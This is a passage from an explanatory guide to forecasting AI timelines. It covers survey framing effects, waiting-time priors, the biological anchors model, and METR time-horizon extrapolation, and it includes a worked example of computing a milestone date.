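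AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives the new dates as 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for full automation of labor. AI Impacts had invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The 2042 date is five years earlier than the previous one, but asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" still moves the date back 56 years, to 2098. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, and according to Portfolio, the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies.

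Forecasts of the same event depend on whether the question asks for a year or a probability. Half of the researchers surveyed in 2023 estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability at fixed times, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away (2040) in the first format and 34 years away (2057) in the second. AI Impacts gives the two formats equal weight to get 2047, since nobody knows which is more accurate.

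The list of years may act as an anchor. Someone who sees "50 years" might take it as a hint that reasonable people expect a long wait. Or people may be reluctant to give very high probabilities. They might say 70% for 50 years ahead, but choose a much nearer year if asked when the chance reaches 70%. The survey can't distinguish these explanations.

The result also depends on calculation. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. If a researcher says 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20 years and 60% in 50 years, the 50% point comes from the fitted curve because the researcher never gave one. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. The published 2047 is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%, so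 it isn't a typical respondent's answer.

A lone forecaster can use both formats on different days. Suppose their percentiles imply a 55% chance by 2046, but a week later they give 35% when asked about 2046 directly. They should look for the reason before settling on either number. If they can't find one, they should report both, because reporting only the 55% would make them seem more certain than they are.

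### Percentages and one-in-X answers

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect in a 2023 survey. It asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. It then showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The examples included a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance of a random newborn becoming president of the United States. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

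The institute introduced a scale that made tiny probabilities easy to express and, at the same time, showed people examples of very rare events. A percentage may also encourage people to think only of whole numbers from 1 to 99. A researcher could separate the effects by giving some people rare examples and others common ones, such as the result of a die roll, and asking half of each group for percentages and half for 1-in-X answers. If the examples caused most of the difference in answers, that would suggest anchoring. If the scale did, people may be unable to turn a vague feeling of "unlikely" into a number.

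AI Impacts doubts that the result undermines its own figures, in which the median researcher gave a 5% or 10% chance of extinction or something similar, depending on the question. It argues that people who meant one in a million but felt obliged to use whole percentages would have written 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave similar or slightly higher numbers than those who hadn't. AI Impacts also knows of only one study that found the effect, and even if other studies found it too, the lower answers wouldn't necessarily be better. Its own three wordings of the extinction question produced similar medians, so how a question is asked doesn't always matter much.

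For AI milestones, the danger is probably greatest at the early end of the distribution. A forecaster who puts a 2% chance on a milestone arriving within a year should ask whether they would also accept "1 in 50", and whether they think the milestone is more likely than an event they would give a 1 in 200 chance.

### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters. In 2025 the institute showed members descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes.

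Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the survey's slowest scenario already assumed a great deal of progress, which might anchor the answers. Forecasters on the platform Metaculus, whom Bouchard considers optimistic about AI, didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Bouchard would have had progress more or less stop in the slowest scenario.

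One of the report's authors replied that the question was about which scenario would match reality best, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. Some people had even taken the opposite view, that the slow scenario had already happened. The author agreed that framing always matters, and said that the institute was testing for it within LEAP and would share more. Bouchard answered that sophistication doesn't protect people from anchoring, and that nobody can tell from one version of a question how much its design affected the answers. Bouchard is right, but without a second version, nobody can show that the scenarios distorted the answers either. A useful test would add a still slower scenario, in which AI stagnates, for randomly chosen panelists. If the scenarios don't anchor people, the share who choose the two slowest options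 combined should be about the same as the share who chose "slow" in the original version.

The blogger titotal (2025) explains another, plainer problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. The panelists had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030, but the report originally said that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. To adapt one of titotal's examples, suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The panelist's expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. This is the best answer under LEAP's scoring rule, which penalises squared errors, but it is well above the 23% chance the panelist gives rapid progress.

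The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one skilled forecaster on the panel admitted to misreading it. The institute corrected the report. Its researchers defended the design because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. They also said the report's main findings didn't depend on this question. Titotal suggested asking for the probability of each scenario directly and adding separate questions that someone can score. A lone forecaster can likewise forecast both the event they care about and an observable substitute.

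LEAP has since asked about dates as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 in which panelists gave timelines for a "rapid AI progress" scenario.

### Telling anchoring from a different question

These effects count as anchoring only if a number alone made the difference. If the wording changes, people may be forecasting a different event, and both answers could be right. If only the response scale changes, the event is the same, but people may find it hard to express the same belief on both scales. Hiding other people's numbers helps with anchoring but doesn't fix a vague definition or an awkward scale.

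| Comparison | What changed | Answers | Is it anchoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks or occupations, 2023 | Wording, an assumption about science, and the preceding questions | 2047 or 2116 | Unclear; people may have imagined different events |
| Fixed probabilities or fixed years, 2023 | Form of the answer | 17 or 34 years | Possibly, if the listed years influenced people |
| Percentage or 1-in-X | Response scale and example probabilities | 5% or 1 in 15 million | Possibly, if the examples influenced people |
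| LEAP's three scenarios | Nothing; the 2025 dispute concerned a single version | 23% of the panel expected to choose "rapid" | Unknown without a second version |

### A one-page protocol

1. Write the milestone as an observable event. Name the source that will settle it, the date that will count and a substitute source.
2. Ask a colleague to describe an achievement that would barely count and one that would barely fall short. Rewrite the definition if you disagree.
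3. List every forecast you remember for this milestone or a similar one, with its source. If the list isn't empty, call your forecast partly blind.
4. List what you may read: measurements, prices, and the methods and results of technical papers. Exclude forecasts, platform medians, articles that quote them, and dates from AI assistants. Add any accidental exposure to the log.
5. Write the year by which you give the milestone a 10% chance, then the year for 90%, and only then the year for 50%.
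6. Save the forecast with today's date, the definition, your reasons and the exposure log. Send a copy to someone else.
7. Spend equal time arguing for a much earlier date and a much later one. Record any change as a new version and say what prompted it.
8. A week later, without looking at your percentiles, write the probability that the milestone will have arrived in 10, 20 and 50 years. If the two sets of answers disagree, find out why or report both.
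9. Follow the same reading rules while you build a model, and record its result before you open anyone else's forecast.

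## Choosing the structure of the model

A model's structure is the set of quantities it uses and the rule that turns them into a date. A forecaster who borrows a structure also adopts its creator's view of what drives AI progress, even if they estimate all the quantities themselves. They can therefore reproduce the model's published date without having looked at it.

For example, superforecasters in a tournament on existential risk predicted some of the inputs to Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that, with their numbers, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2070. When the same superforecasters estimated that probability directly, their median was 3.75%.

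Structures differ mainly in how much they assume about AI. A waiting-time model uses little more than the number of years researchers have been trying. A requirement-and-supply model estimates how much of some input the milestone needs and when developers will have that much. A trend-and-threshold model extends a measured trend until it reaches a stated level.

### Waiting times

Suppose we know only that researchers have tried and failed for n years to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as any human. The fraction of past years in which they succeeded is a poor estimate of next year's chance, because it would be zero even after a single year of trying. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a better rule when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow.

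Laplace's rule assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of n failures followed by a success is p(1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging each of these over all values of p gives:

chance of n failures = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

chance of n failures, then a success = ∫₀¹ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2))

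Dividing the second by the first gives 1/(n + 2), the chance of success next year. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the 2 as two imaginary earlier observations, one success and one failure, which keep the estimate from being exactly 0 or 1.

Davidson (2021) applied the rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He counted each of the 64 years since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field, as a failed attempt, and got about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But he thought this was too high, because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on an arbitrary unit of time. If each month counts as an attempt, the chance within the first ten years rises to 99%.

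Davidson's solution was to choose the first year's chance separately. If it is 1/F, the chance of success in the next year after n failures becomes:

1/(F + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where F = 2. A larger F has the same effect as starting with F − 2 extra years of failure.

The chance of success within several years is one minus the product of the chances of failing in each year. The chance of failing is (F + n − 1)/(F + n) next year and (F + n)/(F + n + 1) the year after. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, so the chance of m more failures is (F + n − 1)/(F + n + m − 1). After 70 failed years, the chance of success within ten more is 1 − (F + 69)/(F + 79), which is 12.3% for F = 2 and 2.6% for F = 300.

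Setting the chance of continued failure to one half gives a median wait of F + n − 1 years. For F = 300, the median wait was 299 years at the start and is 369 years after 70 failures. The annual chance of success has only fallen from 1/300 to 1/370, because 70 years of failure would hardly surprise someone who expected to wait centuries. A low probability from this model therefore comes mostly from the forecaster's choice of F rather than from AI's record of failure.

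### Choosing F without AI forecasts

It's easier to estimate how likely a new field is to succeed within several decades than in its first year. If the chance of success within the first m years is s, then F = 1 + m(1 − s)/s. A 25% chance within 20 years gives F = 61, and a 5% chance within 50 years gives F = 951.

Davidson estimated F by comparing AGI with other kinds of projects and events:

| Comparison | What Davidson assumed | Suggested F | How informative he found it |
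|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 25% succeed within 100 years, or, optimistically, 50% within 50 | About 300, or 50 | Most |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two have happened so far | Above 130 | Somewhat |
| Potentially transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten attempts produce fewer than 0.5 successes in ten years | Above 100 | Weakly |
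| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 unsolved conjectures is solved each year | About 170 | Least |

He settled on 300, with a preferred range of 100 to 1,000, and called all his arguments fairly weak. The conjectures have the best data but the least in common with AGI. For the first comparison, he listed 11 scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years. He had picked fields that succeeded, and the cautious estimate of 300 partly corrects for this.

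None of these comparisons requires an AI forecast. But Davidson says he sometimes limited the inputs using his own judgement of what would be a reasonable chance of AGI by a given year. A forecaster who does this with a famous date in mind may choose an F that reproduces that date. They can avoid this by choosing the comparisons and writing down F, with their reasons, before they calculate anything.

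Taking F from a summary can also cause errors. Epoch AI's summary gives 4% as Davidson's best guess for the first-year chance, but 4% is his result for the chance of AGI by 2036 when F = 300. Using 4% as the first-year chance would make F = 25 and raise the chance within ten years after 70 failures from 2.6% to 9.6%.

The forecaster also has to decide how fast failures should lower the chance. Davidson's full formula is 1/(F + n/v). A larger v suits someone more confident in F. With F = 100, a century of failure lowers the annual chance from 1/100 to 1/110 if v = 10, to 1/200 if v = 1, and to 1/1,100 if v = 0.1. Davidson found the first change too small and the last too large, so he mostly used v = 1. The starting year matters less when F is large. Moving it from 1956 to 2000 raised his estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 12% for F = 100, but only from 4.2% to 4.8% for F = 300.

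The definition of an attempt matters more. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or in the computing power used for the largest AI system, as an attempt. If that computing power triples in a year, the year counts as about 110 attempts. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% using calendar years, 8% using researchers' work and 15% using computing power. The last two were higher because he expected both inputs to grow quickly. Combining the three and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible gave him 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

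The lack of a clear-cut "first trial" isn't a serious problem if the forecaster picks F from the chance of success over several decades, as Davidson did in his comparison with ambitious technologies. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* calls the framework useless because no such trial exists that could have a sensible probability. Davidson also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models, the annual chance of success started much lower than in the simpler model, but after a few decades it was within a factor of two of the simpler model's.

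The framework's bigger problem is that it ignores nearly everything people know about AI. Davidson compares its user to someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only annual reports on research inputs and the news that AGI didn't exist yet. In 2021 he thought this omission made the framework's near-term probabilities of AGI too high, since the best systems were far less capable than AGI. AI has improved so much since then that the same omission could now make them too low. The framework is most useful as a starting point for a forecaster who then adds evidence about current systems.

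### Requirement and supply: biological anchors

The biological anchors model in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) assumes much more about AI. It treats computing power, or compute, as a key bottleneck, according to Epoch AI's summary, and estimates when a developer will be able to afford enough to train a transformative system. The model became one of the most influential forecasts in the field.

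The first step is to estimate how many arithmetic operations the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew this number, so Cotra estimated it by comparison with biology. One of her anchors is the computation a human brain does over a lifetime, and another is all the computation that evolution used to produce that brain. Others are based on the size of the brain or the genome. For an AI model about as large as the brain, the total also depends on its "horizon", which is roughly how long the model has to run before it gets feedback on its performance. This could be seconds or years.

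The anchors range from about 10²⁴ operations at the low end of the lifetime estimate to 10⁵² at the high end of the evolution estimate, according to Epoch AI's review of timeline models. Training GPT-3, the largest AI model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one probability distribution, reserving 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

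The remaining steps estimate how much compute developers will have:

1. Estimate how much algorithms will improve, so that the same result takes fewer operations.
2. Estimate how fast the price of an operation will fall.
3. Estimate how much a developer will spend on training one system.
4. For each year, divide the spending by the price and multiply by the improvement in algorithms. This gives the "effective compute" a developer can afford, measured in operations at 2020 efficiency.
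5. Find what share of the distribution of requirements lies below this amount. That is the chance that training a transformative system will be affordable by that year.

For example, if a developer can afford 10³² effective operations in some year, and the distribution gives a 40% chance that 10³² is enough, the model gives a 40% chance that the milestone is reached by that year. In 2020 the model's median forecast was about 2052.

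*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares the inputs to Cotra's model with later data that John Crox collected from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute, even though both have changed a lot. She ignored the length of training runs, which developers have since extended. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the measured rate was about 200%. Compute grew 3.6-fold each year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grew nearly elevenfold a year.

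Cotra had warned readers about this input: "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The amount had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra expected slower progress on a transformative system because researchers couldn't optimise for it directly, so she lowered the rate. The retrospective cites later research showing that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

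An error in the growth rate can shift the forecast date by years. Suppose the milestone needs 10¹² times as much effective compute as developers have now, and physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year. Developers would need about 18 years if algorithms improve by 30% a year, but less than 12 if they improve by 200%. At the faster rate, making the requirement ten times larger would add only about a year.

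Cotra spent most of her time on the requirement, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, and critics also focused on her unusual anchors. Yet the retrospective reports that the results barely change if the model keeps only its most plausible anchor, a brain-sized system with a horizon of hours to days. One critic, Nostalgebraist, had noticed that such a complicated model could depend on one or two roughly guessed inputs. He was thinking mainly of the assumption that computer chips would keep improving, but also mentioned algorithmic progress.

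Another reviewer, Marius Hobbhahn, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of distributions for quantities such as algorithmic progress. The model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI by the dates that forecasters in early 2026 typically expected. A forecaster who copies this structure should at least put a range on every growth rate.

It's still unclear whether the structure is right. Yudkowsky objected that researchers might discover a new approach that made the calculation irrelevant. The retrospective finds that no such shift has happened yet and that progress has mostly followed compute. But it was written before anyone had built a transformative system, so nobody has tested whether any of the anchors is the right requirement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that nobody has done a systematic independent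 replication of the model.

### Trend and threshold

A forecaster who doesn't trust estimates of the brain's computing power can extend a measurement of what AI systems do. They choose a test score or another quantity, decide what level would count as the milestone, and estimate how fast the quantity grows. If it doubles at a steady rate, the calculation is:

time until the milestone = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current value)

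One of the forecasts behind *AI 2027* has roughly this structure. dynomight explains in *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027* that the forecast starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates each system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The *AI 2027* team required 80% success and assumed that an AI able to do AI research would need a time horizon somewhere between one month and ten years. They also raised the current time horizons slightly, because they thought companies have better systems than the ones they release.

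The blogger likes this framing because people who disagree about AGI can still discuss how fast a real measurement will rise. But the threshold is a matter of judgement, and a system might pass it on METR's tasks and still fail at ordinary work. Developers could also train systems to do well on the test without improving them much at anything else. The structure has no separate quantities for the causes of the trend, such as money, compute and algorithms, so a forecaster can't use it to estimate what would happen if investors stopped increasing their spending. The time-horizon trend became steeper around 2024, so a forecaster also has to decide whether to extend the whole trend or only the recent part.

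Some models add a term for AI speeding up its own development. The simplest version makes each doubling a little faster than the one before. If each takes 10% less time, the second takes 0.9 times as long as the first, the third 0.81 times as long, and so on, so even an infinite number of doublings take only ten times as long as the first. If the first doubling takes six months, the model will reach any threshold within five years, whether that threshold is a month or a million years. The added term would therefore produce an early date for any threshold, which the forecaster may mistake for a result of the data.

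A feedback term can still be reasonable, since AI systems already help researchers write code. The forecaster should estimate how much faster research has become, preferably from measurements, and allow for the possibility that the speed-up is small or limited by something else, such as the supply of chips. Calculating the date without the term as well shows how many years the term removes.

### Drawing the curves by hand

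dynomight doubts that the mathematics in the *AI 2027* forecast adds much. In his view, formal models are most useful when people understand the rules that govern something but can't work out the consequences in their heads. Climate is a good example, because scientists understand clouds, ocean currents and greenhouse gases fairly well, and a computer can simulate how they interact. For the number of countries with nuclear weapons in 2105, he would rather trust a skilled forecaster who starts from the nine that have appeared in 80 years and adjusts for recent politics. He thinks the time-horizon model is closer to this second case. It extends a single line, and nobody knows the rules that line follows.

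As an alternative, he drew 50 curves by hand on a graph of the time-horizon data, each showing a future he considered plausible. In some, the recent acceleration continued, and in others, progress slowed when companies stopped increasing their spending on training. He then counted how many curves had reached a given threshold by each year. The median dates were 2032.3 for tasks of one month, 2034.8 for one year and 2037.7 for ten years.

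The last of these medians is misleading. The 10th percentile is 2029.2 for ten-year tasks but 2029.5 for one-year tasks, although every curve has to pass one year before it reaches ten. The percentiles were probably calculated from only the curves that reached each threshold by 2050. For ten-year tasks, just 54% did. The 90th percentile among them is 2045.0, when only about 49% of all 50 curves had reached ten years, so the true median is a little after 2045 instead of in 2037. Percentiles calculated with this method, or from a computer simulation, should include the futures in which the milestone never arrives.

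In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027* (2025), dynomight drew curves by hand, which made him commit to particular futures. One reader expected the essay to conclude that random lines are as worthless as simple mathematics when neither takes account of the underlying phenomenon. Dynomight's curves weren't random, but the criticism has some force because a hand-drawn curve comes with no explanation. A forecaster can address this by writing a short reason beside each curve, such as "spending levels off in 2029".

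Drawing curves makes a forecast less independent mainly because the forecaster can see where each curve is heading. Someone who has heard that AGI will arrive in 2030 can easily make most of the curves cross the threshold around then. A formula makes this harder if the forecaster chooses the inputs before calculating the date, and it lets a reader change one input and see how the date changes. Someone who prefers to draw should finish all the curves before adding the thresholds to the graph.

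### How to choose

Epoch AI's review shows how much a forecast can depend on the model's structure. The biological anchors model had a median of 2052, Davidson's waiting-time model had a median after 2100, and another model had a median after the year 3000. This last model estimated the fraction of the necessary scientific insights that researchers had already found and assumed they would find the rest at a steady pace. The models define the milestone somewhat differently, but that seems unlikely to account for differences of centuries. According to the review, the later dates are largely due to heavy tails, meaning that the models give substantial probability to arrival several centuries away.

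| Structure | What the forecaster needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | A starting year and a value of F from other fields | How capable AI is and how fast it is improving |
| Requirement and supply | The amount of an input the milestone needs, and trends in its price, use and efficiency | Obstacles unrelated to that input |
| Trend and threshold | A series of measurements, a threshold and a growth rate | The causes of the trend, and so what might end it |
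| Hand-drawn curves | A series of measurements, a threshold and the forecaster's judgement | Any cause the forecaster doesn't think of |

The milestone's definition often determines which structure to use. If the milestone is a system that can complete month-long software projects, the trend in the length of software projects that AI can complete measures nearly the same thing, so a trend-and-threshold model is a natural choice. If the milestone is a system that can do every job, that trend is only indirect evidence. A requirement-and-supply model may be better when an input clearly limits progress and the forecaster can estimate how much of it the milestone requires. If there are no useful measurements, a waiting-time model can still give a vague forecast.

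Some milestones have several requirements. The review describes a model of brain emulation, the computer simulation of an entire human brain, which needs enough computing power, a project that can pay for it, sufficiently detailed scans and a good understanding of neuroscience. The milestone arrives when the last of these is ready. If each has a 50% chance of being ready by 2060 and they are independent, the chance that all four are ready is only about 6%. If they tend to advance together, it could be as high as 50%. A forecaster using this structure therefore has to estimate how strongly the requirements are connected. For example, better scans would probably also speed up neuroscience.

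An independent forecast should use only quantities that the forecaster can estimate without looking up somebody's AI timeline. A quantity such as "the share of the way to AGI that we have already come" usually fails this test, since most people would work it out from a date they already believe. Extra detail can also make a forecast less reliable. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a layperson's guide to biological anchors, praises the method but gives its complexity and many uncertain estimates as reasons to trust it less. A quantity is worth adding only if it could move the date by several years and there is some evidence about its size.

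If two structures seem reasonable, the forecaster should use both and report how much the results differ. Even people who know the models well disagree about which to trust. When Epoch AI's staff weighted the models in the review, one person gave biological anchors ten times as much weight as the waiting-time model, while another gave the waiting-time model slightly more.

### Sketching a structure before reading published ones

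Forecasters who use the same model structure are likely to repeat its mistakes. In 2023 Davidson published an updated version of Cotra's model that let AI speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. But like Cotra, he left out the length of training runs and greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. They may have made these mistakes for separate reasons, and one pair of related models is weak evidence. Still, a second model with a different structure would have been more likely to reveal them.

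Published models can also expose forecasters to the numbers they are trying to avoid. Cotra's model came with a forecasting tool that displayed other people's estimates of its parameters. Those estimates were among the less reliable parts of the model, because *Draft report on AI timelines* says that her work had so far focused on the overall structure and that many inputs weren't pinned down well.

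A forecaster can first spend an hour working out their own structure. They write the milestone at the bottom of a page and, above it, whatever would have to happen just before it. They repeat this for each item until they reach things that somebody measures, such as chip prices or test scores. For the month-long software project, they might write that systems must lose track of long tasks less often, that companies must keep paying for larger training runs, and that running a system for a month must cost less than an engineer. They then add one way the milestone could arrive without their main quantity improving, and one way it could fail to arrive even if that quantity improves. They date the page and keep it with the blind forecast.

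They wait until then to read how others built their models, ideally in copies from which a colleague has removed the dates and parameter values. They will probably find they missed something, since people who have spent months on a model usually think of more than someone can in an hour. For instance, they might not have considered that AI could speed up its own development. If they can explain in their own words why an addition belongs in the model, they can include it, estimate the size of its effect themselves and record where the idea came from.

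## Estimating the parameters and computing a date

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when an AI system could take over most of the work of an AI research engineer, and has chosen a trend-and-threshold model based on METR's time horizons. The model has three parameters: the current time horizon, its doubling time, and the threshold, which is the length of task a system must manage before it could take over the work. The numbers below illustrate the method and are not a forecast.

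The wait is the doubling time × log₂(threshold / current time horizon), where the logarithm is the number of doublings needed. Going from 16 hours to 128 hours takes three doublings, or one year if the doubling time is four months.

### The starting value

METR gives each AI system about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

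METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, none of which is longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) also reports that humans had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and that it relied on estimates for the other 26.

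When a model's time horizon is close to the length of the longest test tasks, small choices in the analysis can change the estimate a lot. In March, METR (2026) analyzed Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest time horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Leaving out the tasks that anyone can read online reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Oddly, the estimate also fell, from 12 hours to 9, when METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that METR's interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours.

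An error of this size changes the date relatively little because the formula uses the logarithm of the starting value. If the true value is 8 hours instead of 16, reaching the milestone takes exactly one more doubling.

The success rate can matter more. Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon was just over an hour, about a tenth of its 50% time horizon. A forecaster who requires 80% success therefore starts more than three doublings further back, which adds about 13 months if the doubling time is four months. This is another reason to state the success rate in the milestone's definition.

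On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker at work requiring judgement. Anyone who wants a real date should start from this update and refit the doubling time to the new tasks, because changing the tasks also changes earlier estimates. When METR enlarged its test in January 2026, its estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 35% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The example takes both its numbers from the January version of the test so that they are comparable.

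### Refitting the doubling time

Forecasters are probably most tempted to copy the doubling time. Many people have heard that AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, or every four, without knowing which models the figure is based on. The seven-month figure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure and fitted a trend to models released since 2019. Anyone can refit the trend in a few minutes using METR's January table and the models' release dates.

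GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. The time horizon therefore doubled about 6.5 times (log₂(320/3.5)) in 986 days, or about once every 151 days.

| Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 (986 days) | 3.5 to 320 minutes | 151 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (273 days) | 60 to 320 minutes | 113 days |
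| METR's fit since 2019 | Several models | 196 days |
| METR's fit since 2023 | Several models | 131 days |
| METR's fit since 2024 | Several models | 89 days |

A trend line through only two models is sensitive to error in either measurement. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Replacing the estimate of 320 minutes with these two values gives a doubling time of 76 to 182 days since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 128 to 176 days since GPT-4. The range is narrower for the longer period because the same error is spread over more doublings. Both ranges are somewhat too wide, since METR (2026) notes that its errors for different models are correlated, which makes comparisons between models a bit more reliable than the individual estimates.

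METR also corrected a mistake in its method in March 2026, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5's time horizon fell by the full 20% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed the same, the doubling time between them would rise from 113 days to 130.

The recent period seems more relevant to a forecast, but some of its speed may be misleading. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling is equally hard. Tasks that take a human 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. About three of the 6.5 doublings since GPT-4 fall within that easier range. METR's 89-day trend may also include some of these easier doublings, because GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, had a time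 horizon of about five minutes. The 113-day figure excludes them because it starts at an hour, but it depends on just two models.

The choice of period matters more than the details of METR's method. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though the time horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's time horizon but doesn't change the doubling time.

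Doubling times of three, four and seven months roughly cover the range in the table and correspond to growth of 16-fold, 8-fold and 3.3-fold a year. A forecaster can estimate the yearly growth separately and check whether it matches the doubling time, which is a quick way to catch a number they wrote down without really believing it.

### Nine dates

The threshold is the hardest parameter to estimate, because nobody has observed an AI system take over a research engineer's work. The forecaster tries a working month (167 hours), a working year (2,000 hours) and five working years (10,000 hours). Counting from March 2026, the formula gives nine results:

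| Doubling time | 167 hours | 2,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 months (January 2027) | 21 months (December 2027) | 28 months (July 2028) |
| 4 months | 14 months (May 2027) | 28 months (July 2028) | 37 months (April 2029) |
| 7 months | 24 months (March 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) | 65 months (August 2031) |

The median of the nine results is 28 months, or July 2028. This doesn't mean there is a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by then, because the nine combinations may not be equally likely.

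Changing one parameter at a time from the middle cell shows that the doubling time matters most. Raising the doubling time from three months to seven lengthens the wait from 21 months to 49, a difference of 28. Raising the threshold from a month to five years lengthens the wait from 14 months to 37, a difference of about 24. Lowering the starting value across METR's whole interval, from 55 hours to 8.5, lengthens the wait from 21 months to 32, a difference of 11.

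The doubling time has the largest effect, even though its highest value is only 2.3 times its lowest, while the thresholds differ by a factor of 60. A doubling time that is 10% too short makes the estimated wait 10% too short, which is nearly three months here. A threshold that is 10% too low shortens the estimated wait by about two weeks. So an extra day of research is better spent on the doubling time than on whether the threshold should be 2,000 or 2,200 hours. The effects also depend on each other. With a seven-month doubling time, going from the lowest threshold to the highest moves the date by 41 months.

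A later reading from the same test would help settle the doubling time. If the time horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, it should have reached about 102 hours by November with a doubling time of three months, 64 hours with four months, and 35 hours with seven.

### Simulating the uncertainty

Nine cells are a crude way to describe what the forecaster believes, because each parameter could take many other values and some are likelier than others. Monte Carlo simulation deals with this by drawing random numbers:

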